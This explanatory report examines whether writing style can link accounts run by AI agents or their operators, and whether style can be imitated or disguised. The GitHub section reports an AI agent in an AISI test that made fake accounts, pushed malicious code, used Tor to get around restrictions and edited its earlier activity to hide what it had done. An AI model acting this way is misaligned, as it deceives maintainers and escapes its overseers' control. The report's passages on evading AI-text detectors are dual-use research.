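Stylometrists value function words and punctuation partly because writers rarely keep track of them and so rarely try to disguise them. Jamie Starbuck, for example, noticed how often his wife used semicolons but not where she put them.

An operator can change a model's writing habits with a line in a system prompt, without the self-awareness people need to change their own. How well this works depends on the model and the habit. Freeburg asked 12 models for 1,000-word essays, first without restrictions and then with instructions to write flowing prose without headings, lists or bold text. The formatting disappeared almost completely from every model's essays. But GPT-4.1's em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words, and some models kept using them even when Freeburg explicitly banned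 them.

Freeburg proposes that models learn to use dashes as dividers from web text full of formatting marks, and that they still use em dashes when told to avoid formatting because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because Freeburg did not vary the training text.

Makers can also give users more control. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow a custom instruction to leave out em dashes, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*.

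Less noticeable habits may be harder to control. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced their changes to word length and emotional vocabulary by about 55%, but reduced their changes to the proportion of function words by only 10 to 15%. A specific instruction about function words might have worked better, but few operators would think to write one. They are even less likely to think about the character a model uses as an apostrophe, and Rudnicka and Juzek's models used eight different ones.

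These leftover habits help identify the model, not the operator. A habit that comes from the instructions can be better evidence of who the operator is. If both accounts always put "so-called" before "water tests", one person may have reused an unusual prompt. A shared lack of em dashes would be much weaker evidence, because many unrelated operators tell models to avoid them.

### A text has one author

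One person usually writes a forum post, though human writing has always had editors and ghostwriters. AI assistance makes mixed authorship much more common, and the resulting text doesn't fit neatly into the categories of human and AI. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that some definitions of machine-generated text include anything a machine has modified, while others cover only what it generates. A post that a member wrote and ChatGPT polished could therefore count as human-written or AI-written, depending on the definition.

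The largest study of how such polishing affects style, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The team measured how widely writing complexity varies within a collection of texts. This variance declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. Greater AI use predicted later declines in the stories and abstracts, but not clearly in the news.

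Because other things changed over the same years, the team also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed much the same, but the variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50% across datasets and models. However, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, the variance rose, though not by a statistically significant amount.

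When styles vary less, chance resemblance is more common, so two members who polish their posts with the same assistant could look like one writer. Some traces of the original writers survive, however. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age and political affiliation from people's texts. After language models rewrote the texts, the F1 scores dropped by about six percentage points but stayed above chance.

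Newer models have a similar effect. In *Voice Under Revision*, each of the 13 measures of style moved in the same direction for all three models. The team then tried to match each improved story to its original among the 300, using character patterns and word length. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall changes by only about a third.

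Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured the effect on authorship attribution directly. They trained methods on people's original writing, then tested them on new messages before and after a small Qwen model rewrote the messages for clarity and professionalism. These are the results for LUAR, the style-embedding method:

| Texts | Possible authors | Right author, original | Right author, rewritten |
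|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Workplace email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

News was the exception because each journalist covered a particular subject, which the rewriting did not change. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash had similar effects on the blogs and email. Light correction with a conventional grammar checker lowered LUAR's accuracy on the blogs by 15 percentage points, compared with 66.5 for the full rewrite.

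Collecting more messages didn't solve the problem. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify every writer, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off at about 50%. Guessing would give 5%, so rewriting left some trace of the writer's style. The test always compared rewritten messages with unedited ones, as the moderator would if somebody polished the posts on one account but not the other. It didn't cover the case where the same assistant polished both.

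Heavier AI editing can also obscure other clues, such as traces of the writer's native language. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), the accuracy of identifying that language fell from 88.9% to 28.7% as AI editing progressed from grammar correction to paraphrasing. Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reports that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar, so an assistant may become a partial author of the content as well as the wording.

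People also pick up words from language models. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyses more than 737,000 hours of podcasts selected for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in these podcasts after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a chatbot led participants to adopt some of its words. Someone who writes every post without AI help may therefore still share a few habits with a model.

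### Finding a fair comparison

The likelihood ratio for Harbourlight and mk1974 has to separate the operator's contribution from everything else the accounts have in common. The reference population should therefore consist of AI-run accounts that have different operators but use the same version of the same model and post about similar subjects at similar length. The moderator would measure how often pairs of these accounts match and how often pairs run by one operator match under the same conditions. If 80% of the same-operator pairs and 60% of the different-operator pairs matched, the ratio would be only about 1.3.

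She can't create this population by herself, because if she wrote 50 system prompts and generated posts from each, all 50 accounts would have the same operator. She would need 50 people to independently write the kind of prompts that real operators use, which outsiders rarely see. Existing AI-run accounts would be more realistic, but she doesn't know who operates each one. She would also need to know which model wrote Harbourlight's posts. If she can name only the maker, she has to allow for several versions.

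Any such collection would soon go out of date. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends that experts limit their claims about source models to particular versions and keep updating their test data. Geng and Poibeau think that a definitive benchmark for detecting AI text may never exist, because models keep changing and people use them in many ways.

The human texts in a reference population also become outdated. Pew Research Center found that words, phrases and punctuation characteristic of AI text had become more common in a sample of 490,000 English web pages. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that em-dash use roughly tripled in the discussion sections of medical preprints after generative models became public. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the em-dash rate in US Congress press releases in 2025 was more than twice its earlier level.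 The rate also rose within the same offices, so the arrival of new offices with new staff can't fully explain the increase. Neither em-dash study could establish whether AI had drafted the texts, edited them or merely influenced their writers.

Texts from before ChatGPT are safer to label as human, but they no longer represent how people write. AVShift found no measurable AI-era shift, but this doesn't remove the problem, because nobody knew which of its texts had AI help.

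### Where the assumptions still hold

Each assumption remains useful under limited conditions:

| Assumption | When it still holds | What a match or difference then reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Different writers differ | People write unaided, or the accounts use different models | The person or the model |
| One writer keeps one style | The model version and instructions stay the same | The combination of model and instructions |
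| Style changes slowly | The period contains no update or switch of model | A possible change of instructions or writer |
| Habits are unconscious | The operator neither notices nor measures the habit | Usually the model |
| A text has one author | The software posts the model's output without human editing | The model and its instructions |

The moderator's task would be easiest if one operator had typed some posts by hand on both accounts. She could then apply the ordinary methods for human writing to those posts, if she could find them and they contained enough text. AI detectors could help her find them, but they are least reliable on short posts, and a ten-word reply would contain little of anyone's style.

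For fully automated accounts, the operator's own contribution lies mainly in the choice of model, the instructions and the material the model receives.

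## Can accounts run by one AI agent or operator be linked by style?

In July 2026, an AI agent created several accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and used them to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given the agent a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and says no real-world harm followed.

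*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt and used a fake account to vouch for its own code. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the agent first researched the project's maintainers. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, with the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models switched off.

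The agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI's security monitoring detected the Tor traffic, and staff then read the agent's records. Writing style played no part in the discovery. Because the records show who was behind the accounts, this is a useful case for asking what someone could have worked out from the comments alone.

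Style would probably not have helped much to link the fake accounts described in Constantin (2026), *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. Short comments are hard to classify as human or AI. One message from the agent, which Constantin quotes, reads "I don't think your warning is fair", and anybody could have written that. Identifying the model's maker would not have helped much either. The project's files included CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, point out that a human maintainer who uses AI coding assistants would explain the file. If honest contributors to the project also wrote their comments with Claude, a comment that sounded like Claude would have been unremarkable. Shared content might have been more revealing, for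 instance if two supposedly independent reviewers had made the same odd mistake about the code.

The case also complicates the idea of an operator. AISI was the operator because it set up the agent, but it never asked for any fake accounts. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. An account can thus pass from one agent to another, and its style may not change if both use the same model and instructions. Claude is not the only model that behaves this way. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's model also invented identities and posted comments from fake accounts.

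### One operator or two, one model or two

The moderator has a similar problem but no records. She has to work out what Harbourlight and mk1974 would look like under each possible arrangement of operators, models and personas.

Suppose, using invented figures, that persona and topic account for 50% of the differences in style between AI-run accounts on her forum, the model for 40%, and the operator's habits, such as a phrase they put in every prompt, for 10%. If these three influences are independent, she can estimate how alike two accounts should be by adding the percentages for the influences they share. A total of 0% means the accounts are no more alike than two random ones, and 100% means they differ only by chance.

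| Who runs the accounts | Similarity with the same persona and topic | Similarity with different personas and topics | What a verifier should return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one model | 100 | 50 | Same model. Same operator only if they share something rare among other accounts on that model |
| One operator, two models | 60 | 10 | Different models. Operator undecided, unless a rare habit appears in both accounts |
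| Two operators, one model | 90 | 40 | Same model. Operator undecided |
| Two operators, two models | 50 | 0 | Different models. Operator undecided |

When personas differ, accounts run by two unrelated operators on the same model have a similarity score of 40, while one operator's accounts on two models score only 10. Two unrelated operators' accounts could score 90 if both operators copied the same persona from a public list of prompts. No threshold on a single similarity score can sort these cases by operator, so a verifier should report separate results for the model and the operator. It should almost never output "different operators", because one person can easily run two models.

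Knowing that both accounts use the same model removes some of the confusion. If the personas differ, the moderator would then have to tell a score of 50 from a score of 40, and chance variation between posts could easily hide that gap. The size of the gap depends on the operator's share. If that share were zero, one operator's accounts would look as alike as two strangers' accounts. If it were 30% and the persona's share fell to match, the scores would be 70 and 40, which would be much easier to tell apart.

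### Recognising agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026 as a close copy of Reddit. Anyone can register an agent, which then checks the site on a schedule and posts without a person approving each action. Its operator influences it mainly through a system prompt or persona file. The accounts therefore come from many operators who write their own prompts and use various models, so their posts are more realistic than text generated for a laboratory test.

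For *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 73,899 posts and comments from five Moltbook communities and 189,838 from the matching Reddit communities, all from the same two weeks. They trained a classifier to identify which of 50 accounts had written a text from the words in it, giving more weight to less common words. It identified the correct account for 89.6% of the Moltbook texts and 45.8% of the Reddit texts.

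Two features of the data could have made the agents look more recognisable than they were. First, word choice depends on topic as well as style, so the team repeated the test with only eight measures: average word, sentence and post length, variety of vocabulary, and the rates of questions, exclamations, hedging words and words that express certainty. Second, agents post far more than people, which gives a classifier more to learn from. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 texts in the two weeks, compared with 216 for the busiest Reddit user, so the team also ran tests with the same number of texts from every account.

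| Test with 50 accounts | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Words, all texts | 89.6% | 45.8% |
| Words, 50 texts per account | 87.3% | 44.9% |
| Words, 25 texts per account | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| Words, 10 texts per account | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Eight style measures, all texts | 48.6% | 14.7% |
| Eight style measures, 10 texts per account | 43.8% | 12.8% |

When every account supplies the same number of texts, guessing would be right 2% of the time. The exact figures vary a little between runs, and another run of the ten-text test gave 75.2% for agents and 33.4% for people. But the agents were far easier to recognise than the people in every version of the test, so posting volume does not explain the gap.

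Greater consistency explains some of it. Post length varied 36% less within an agent's account than within a person's, and sentence length varied 30% less. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to fixed prompts or settings. Agents also asked questions at a somewhat steadier rate. On the other five measures, agents varied about as much as people or slightly more.

The differences between agents seem to matter more. In a plot of the accounts by style, most agents fell into one tight cluster, while a minority with extreme habits lay far outside it. Reddit users were spread more evenly. An agent with extreme habits is easy to recognise, but two agents from the middle of the cluster will look alike whoever runs them, so linking accounts by style would produce many false matches there.

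Differences between models can't account for the whole result. If the 50 agents had used ten models, with five agents on each, a classifier that identified every model perfectly and then guessed among its five agents would have been right 20% of the time. The remaining accuracy would have to come from instructions, topics and repeated templates. It is therefore plausible that the instructions people write leave a clear mark on an agent's posts. Linking accounts also requires that two sets of instructions by the same person leave similar marks.

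### Why linking two accounts is harder

The Moltbook classifier learned from an account's posts and then had to recognise more posts from the same account. It could use anything that stayed constant, including the model, the persona, the favourite subjects and the usual length. Most of these cues no longer help when the moderator asks whether one operator runs two accounts. Under the invented shares above, a classifier can use all 100 points of style to recognise a known account. If two accounts use the same model but different personas, it can use only the operator's 10 points to link them, because any other operator using that model would share the model's 40.

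Suppose Harbourlight is instructed to write as a retired nurse who calls everyone "my dear", and mk1974 as a curt engineer. A classifier could recognise every Harbourlight post by the phrase "my dear". It would correctly classify mk1974's posts as coming from a different account, but that would not help the moderator determine whether one person set up both accounts.

Goyal and colleagues did not know which models, prompts or operators were behind the accounts, so their test could not measure how well style links accounts run by the same operator. They also cite a study which found that only a minority of active Moltbook agents were autonomous. Where a person closely directed an agent or wrote its posts, that person's habits may have made the account easier to recognise than a fully automated one.

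A search for shared operators would also involve far more comparisons. The classifier chose among 50 accounts, which always included the right one. The full collection had 5,042 agents, or about 12.7 million pairs, and the search would have to consider every pair with no guarantee that any given agent shared an operator with another.

An investigator could still get leads from the classifier's mistakes, as Afroz and colleagues did on underground forums. On Moltbook, the classifier might attribute posts by an agent missing from its training data to another agent with the same operator, but it might just as easily attribute them to a different operator's agent that uses the same model and a similar prompt. Without a list of which operator runs each agent, the investigator couldn't tell which leads were correct.

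### Topics and templates

An account can also be recognisable by its subject matter. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied Moltbook posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what agents are owed. Among those about legal and regulatory news, 46% came from one account. A classifier could learn to recognise that account by its subject alone, but it would then be no help in finding a second account that the same operator used to post about cooking.

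Using only the eight style measures lowered accuracy on Moltbook from 89.6% to 48.6%. Some of that drop must come from losing information about topic. But the eight measures are averages that also leave out nearly everything stylometrists normally measure, including the rates of individual function words, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original result came from topic.

Another experiment by Goyal and colleagues offers weak evidence that agents keep their habits when the subject changes. A classifier identified which of the five communities a Moltbook text came from with 60.3% accuracy, which rose to 80.2% after the team removed every agent that had posted in more than one community. They suggest that the removed agents had carried their style between communities and so blurred the differences. That would make linking accounts easier, but those agents may instead have posted about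 the same subject everywhere. Training a classifier on agents' posts in the philosophy community and testing it on the same agents' posts about trading could separate the two explanations. There would be plenty of data, because about a third of the agents posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users.

If an agent fills in the same template every few hours, the classifier may succeed by recognizing near-copies of its training texts, a risk that Dietrich's study also faced. Knowing one persona's template does little to help identify the operator's next persona, unless the operator reuses the template.

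Other templates come from the platform. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent with Moltbook's instructions installed downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. They found six changes to Moltbook's instruction files over 40 days. Agents responded at once to firm limits, such as a cap on how often they could post, but ignored gentle advice like "stay on topic" until it became a step in the checklist. Daily posts fell by half after a March redesign of the checklist.

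A checklist that all the agents follow can't help a classifier tell them apart, so it doesn't explain the 89.6%. But it makes accounts with different operators more alike, which raises the risk of false links. It can also make thousands of unrelated accounts change behaviour on the same day, as a model update can.

An agent's description of itself seems to be a poor guide to its posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community matching their profile biography. This is only weak evidence that personas have little effect, because 92.5% of the communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. An agent could have written about the topics in its biography in a community whose name didn't match them.

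### Adding up evidence over many posts

With dozens of posts from each account, the moderator may be able to build strong evidence out of weak evidence. Suppose each of mk1974's posts is 1.5 times as probable if Harbourlight's operator also runs mk1974 as it is if somebody else does. If the posts are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

combined ratio = 1.5 × 1.5 × … × 1.5 (20 times) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

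If she had started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the accounts shared an operator, a ratio of 3,300 would have raised it to about 77%.

But posts written under one system prompt are not independent. Suppose mk1974 always writes "the so-called water tests", as Harbourlight does, and that 60% of the accounts run by Harbourlight's operator have this habit, as do 40% of comparable accounts run by other people. The ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If a line in the prompt produces the phrase, then if one post contains it, they all will. Twenty posts then give the same information as one, so the combined ratio is still 1.5, and the probability of a shared operator would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

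Most habits fall between these extremes, because the prompt makes them more likely without fixing them completely. Statisticians often handle repeated measurements of this kind by working out how many independent ones they are worth:

effective number of posts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of posts, and ρ is the correlation between the evidence from one post and the evidence from another, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Raising 1.5 to the power of the effective number gives a rough combined ratio:

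| Correlation between posts | Effective number in 20 posts | Combined ratio from 20 posts | Highest ratio from any number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3,300 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 16 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the ratio from 3,300 to 16. The effective number of posts can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so at this correlation a thousand posts would count as fewer than ten independent ones, and the ratio could not pass 58. An account that posts every few minutes therefore gives the moderator much less evidence about its operator than the same number of independent posts would.

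The ratio for each post also has to come from a comparison with other operators' accounts on the same model. Otherwise, multiplying the ratios for twenty posts could make the moderator very confident of a shared operator when she had only found evidence of a shared model.

Posts written under a new prompt are more useful than additional posts written under the same one. If mk1974's operator rewrote the account's prompt twice during the month, the moderator would have posts written under three of that person's prompts. A habit that appeared under all three would be more likely to come from the operator than a habit that appeared under just one. But she would have to work out when the prompt changed and rule out a switch of model.

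She could avoid estimating the correlation by treating all of an account's posts as a single item and calibrating one similarity score for each pair of accounts. The score then already reflects any repetition within an account. But calibration requires many pairs of accounts whose operators she knows.

### An experiment with known operators

Researchers could produce such pairs by recruiting 60 people as operators. Each person would set up four accounts, one for each combination of two models and two personas. All 60 would get the same short descriptions of the personas, say a retired nurse and an engineer, and would write the full system prompts on their own. The accounts would then post in the same discussions using the same software, so that neither topic nor platform instructions could identify an operator.

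The 240 accounts would form 28,680 pairs:

| Model | Persona | Pairs with one operator | Pairs with two operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 120 | 7,080 |
| Different | Same | 120 | 7,080 |
| Different | Different | 120 | 7,080 |
| Same | Same | None | 7,080 |

The top row is most relevant to the moderator's problem. If a verification method scored the 120 pairs with one operator no higher than the 7,080 pairs with two, it would have found no evidence of a shared operator. If 30% of the one-operator pairs and 5% of the two-operator pairs scored above some threshold, a score above it would have a likelihood ratio of 6. A moderator could then raise a prior estimate of a 10% chance of a shared operator to 40%.

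The second and third rows would show whether any trace remains after a change of model. The bottom row would show how often two unrelated operators are mistaken for one when they choose the same character for their agents, which is likely to be the most common source of false accusations.

A separate group of operators should supply the training data, so that the method can't succeed by memorising the people in the test. The researchers should also score the accounts on 1, 5, 20 and 40 posts each. If the evidence stopped growing after five posts, they would know the posts were highly correlated and could replace the guessed values in the table above with measured ones.

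An experiment of this size could show whether operators leave a usable trace, but not whether it would be safe to search a whole platform for it. Even if the method made no false links among 7,080 pairs, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,400. The uncertainty is even greater because all the pairs come from the same 60 people. Searching the 10,000-account platform described earlier would require a rate of about 1 in 125,000.

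The volunteers' prompts might also be tidier than real ones, which researchers could check using Moltbook. Operators there usually claim an agent by posting from their own social media account, so agents claimed from the same account could be labeled as having the same operator. These labels could miss some pairs, since someone who wanted to hide a connection could claim each agent from a different account. Researchers would also need to protect the operators' privacy. Goyal and colleagues say they did not intend their own analysis to identify or track particular agents or operators.

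Neither dataset would cover AISI's test, in which the agent invented the identities itself. To cover that case, researchers could simulate one agent creating two accounts, and compare them with accounts that two separate agents created from identical instructions. The accounts in each pair would share a model, a prompt and an operator. If a method couldn't distinguish the two pairs, a stylistic match between two such accounts could not show that a single agent ran both.

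## Can writing style be imitated or disguised?

Suppose mk1974's operator wants to mislead the moderator. The operator could try to make the posts look like those of a trusted member, such as a retired water engineer who has posted for ten years. A less ambitious aim would be to make them look as if any human wrote them. Or the operator may only want to hide the connection with Harbourlight, by disguising which model writes for both accounts or who runs them. An operator who succeeds at one of these aims may still fail at another.

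### Passing as a particular person

Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could imitate ordinary people well enough to pass authorship verification. They used emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60. From each collection they took one text by somebody else, gave GPT-4o samples of each target's writing, and had it rewrite the text in that person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, ranging from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model made plans, wrote several drafts and voted on them. They then ran n-gram tracing, the ranking-based impostors method, LambdaG and three neural networks (LUAR, STAR and AdHominem) on the rewritten texts, and converted the scores to calibrated likelihood ratios.

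The imitations mostly failed, with the large majority of likelihood ratios favouring a different author, most strongly for tweets and least strongly for emails. No kind of prompt was consistently better than the others, so the elaborate procedure gained little over the one-sentence prompt. The imitations were most effective against AdHominem. Many of its ratios were close to 1, which favours neither the same author nor a different one. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected slightly fewer imitations than genuine texts by other people.

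LUAR and STAR, by contrast, rejected imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. The largest difference was on emails, where the rejection rate for imitations was higher by 69% for LUAR and 40% for n-gram tracing, in relative terms. These increases are less impressive than they sound, because LUAR performed poorly on genuine emails to begin with. A rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR can have rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by other people.

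Zeng and Nini think the imitations were easier because GPT-4o repeats itself too little. A person reuses favourite words and phrases, and verification methods look for that repetition. The imitations had a higher share of distinct words than the targets' own writing, shrank less when compressed, and had higher entropy, which measures how unpredictable the words are:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

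Here p₁ to pₙ are each distinct word's share of the text. If a writer uses four words equally often, the entropy is 2. If one word makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to about 1.36. The explanation fits n-gram tracing well, because a text with few repeated phrases has few chances to match the target's phrases. It is more speculative for LUAR and STAR, whose internal workings are hard to interpret. Zeng and Nini suggest that these networks may have been partly detecting AI text rather than comparing authors.

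GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the study tested only prompting and used no human judges. Every imitation in a collection was a rewrite of the same text, so the results depend on only three source texts.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) ran a similar test on six newer models. They gave each model three Amazon reviews by one person, totaling about 2,100 words, and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR embedding was close enough to those of the person's real reviews to pass as theirs. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, about one in 15 pairs of reviews by different people would also pass. Five of the six models therefore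 probably did no better than a stranger who wasn't trying to imitate the person.

Gemini's success came largely from copying. Each set of 200 Gemini reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples, and telling it not to copy made little difference. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 identical sentences when they compared the same people's real reviews with one another. An investigator who had the original reviews could expose this imitation with a text search. The other models mostly reused fewer phrases than people do, which supports Zeng and Nini's explanation.

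Consistent writers were easier to imitate, but an unusual style made no reliable difference. The 100 reviewers in the test were the most consistent of 2,144, so the models would probably have done worse with typical people. Gupta and Ishihara report that *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found models better at imitating individuals in news and email than in blogs and forums.

More determined attempts can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a study by Alperin and colleagues in which planned attacks using open models fooled verification systems in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. A model may also already know a prolific writer's style. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, asked it for two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it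 rated as familiar and could identify from real comments. It never named the target for the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor could identify. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, they may be caricatures that only Opus 5.5 would recognise. But the result suggests that the water engineer with ten years of posts is a more practical target than a newcomer.

An operator with a lot of someone's writing can also fine-tune a model on it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of award-winning authors with imitations by graduates and students of writing programmes. Readers with the same training strongly preferred the human imitations when the models had only prompts and examples. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author, these readers chose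 its version as truer to the author's style about 74% of the time. This is the best evidence that imitation can work, but it concerns what readers notice in short literary passages. The study did not test verification methods, and most forum members have not written several books that a model could be trained on.

### Passing as any human

In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, measured how well style imitation hides AI text from detectors. Its team took five passages by each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT. It showed them to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for a new piece in the same style. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a basic prompt with no samples. This gave 297 passages of each kind, most of about 500 words. The table shows the share of AI passages that each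 detector missed:

| Detector | Basic prompt | Imitation, all genres | Imitation, blogs | Imitation, fiction | Imitation, scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* brought the study wider attention in August, giving the average miss rate as 13%. Some of the misses were "mixed" verdicts from Pangram and GPTZero, which Epoch AI counted as misses because AI had written the whole passage. Counting these verdicts as detections lowers Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Miss rates also vary greatly by model and genre. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientific writing but none of the fiction by Claude or GPT-5.5. Forum posts are probably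 closest to blogs, though most are far shorter than 500 words.

Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, found a larger effect with a different detector. They had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-written answers using writing samples from 55 named authors, and the detector's average AI score fell from 67.9% to 11.2%. Scores varied by author, with all the rewrites based on ten authors scoring zero and those based on six others still averaging above 50%. Rewrites that borrowed more five-word sequences from the sample tended to score lower, so copied human wording may explain some of the drop, but rewrites with hardly any borrowing still averaged only 15.2%. Ameen and colleagues did not test rewriting without an author's sample, so they can't say how much the imitation itself contributed.

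Fine-tuning had the strongest effect. In the study of literary authors, Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted imitations but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed habits, such as a high density of clichés, that had helped make the prompted texts detectable. The study used models and detectors from 2025, and newer detectors might do better.

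### Why fooling a detector is easier

Zeng and Nini's imitations failed, while some of Epoch AI's succeeded. The newer models may explain part of this, but the tests also measured different things. A detector checks only whether a person wrote the text, while a verification method checks whether one particular person did.

Suppose AI posts on the forum average 20 words per sentence, human members' averages range from 6 to 17, and the water engineer averages 8. An AI imitation of the engineer that averages 14 would look human because it falls within the human range, but it still wouldn't look like the engineer.

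A borderline result also helps an imitator pass as human, but not as the engineer. Detector companies try hard to avoid accusing human writers, so borderline text usually passes as human. Passing as the engineer requires positive evidence of a match. Even though passing as human is the easier test, the detectors caught between 82% and 90% of Epoch AI's imitations.

Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, measured both things on the same texts. In an earlier study, 81 people had written two short personal pieces each without AI, such as condolences or wedding vows, and had edited AI drafts of others to sound like themselves. Maier and colleagues showed one unaided piece by each person to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had the models write new pieces in that style, and compared the results with the other unaided piece. These are the average LUAR similarities:

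| Text | Similarity to the person's own writing |
|---|---|
| Draft by the older model o4-mini, with no sample | 0.498 |
| The same draft after the person edited it | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with one sample | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5, with one sample | 0.649 |
| The person's other unaided piece | 0.701 |

Claude closed 71% of the gap between the plain AI draft and the person's own writing, calculated as (0.643 − 0.498) ÷ (0.701 − 0.498). GPT-5.5 closed slightly more. Both came closer to people's natural style than most people did when they edited an AI draft.

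The 71% is measured from an AI draft, and another human's writing might also score well above 0.498, so the figure doesn't show how close the imitations came to passing as the person. A classifier could still separate the imitations from human writing, with an AUC of 0.95 for Claude and 0.93 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, most of the separation came from text length, which alone gave an AUC of 0.88. Length was almost useless for Claude, so the classifier must have relied on style. An imitation can therefore move close to a person's style on average and still carry traces of the model that wrote it.

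### Hiding the model

Those traces can be specific enough to identify the model. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on word counts from human reviews and from the six models' imitations. It identified the right source about 87% of the time, even though every model was imitating someone else's writing. Grok's imitations, for example, were often recognizable by the word "Compared". Gemini was the hardest to identify, at under 74%, and the classifier mistook its reviews for human ones more often than any other model's, presumably because so many of their sentences were written by humans. However, the classifier was trained on imitations written under the same instructions as those it was tested on, and one trained on the models' ordinary writing might do worse.

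Developers can also train a model to avoid detection. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), such training lowered detectors' performance by 5 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. One detector that had caught 99% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 5% caught fewer than 20% afterwards.

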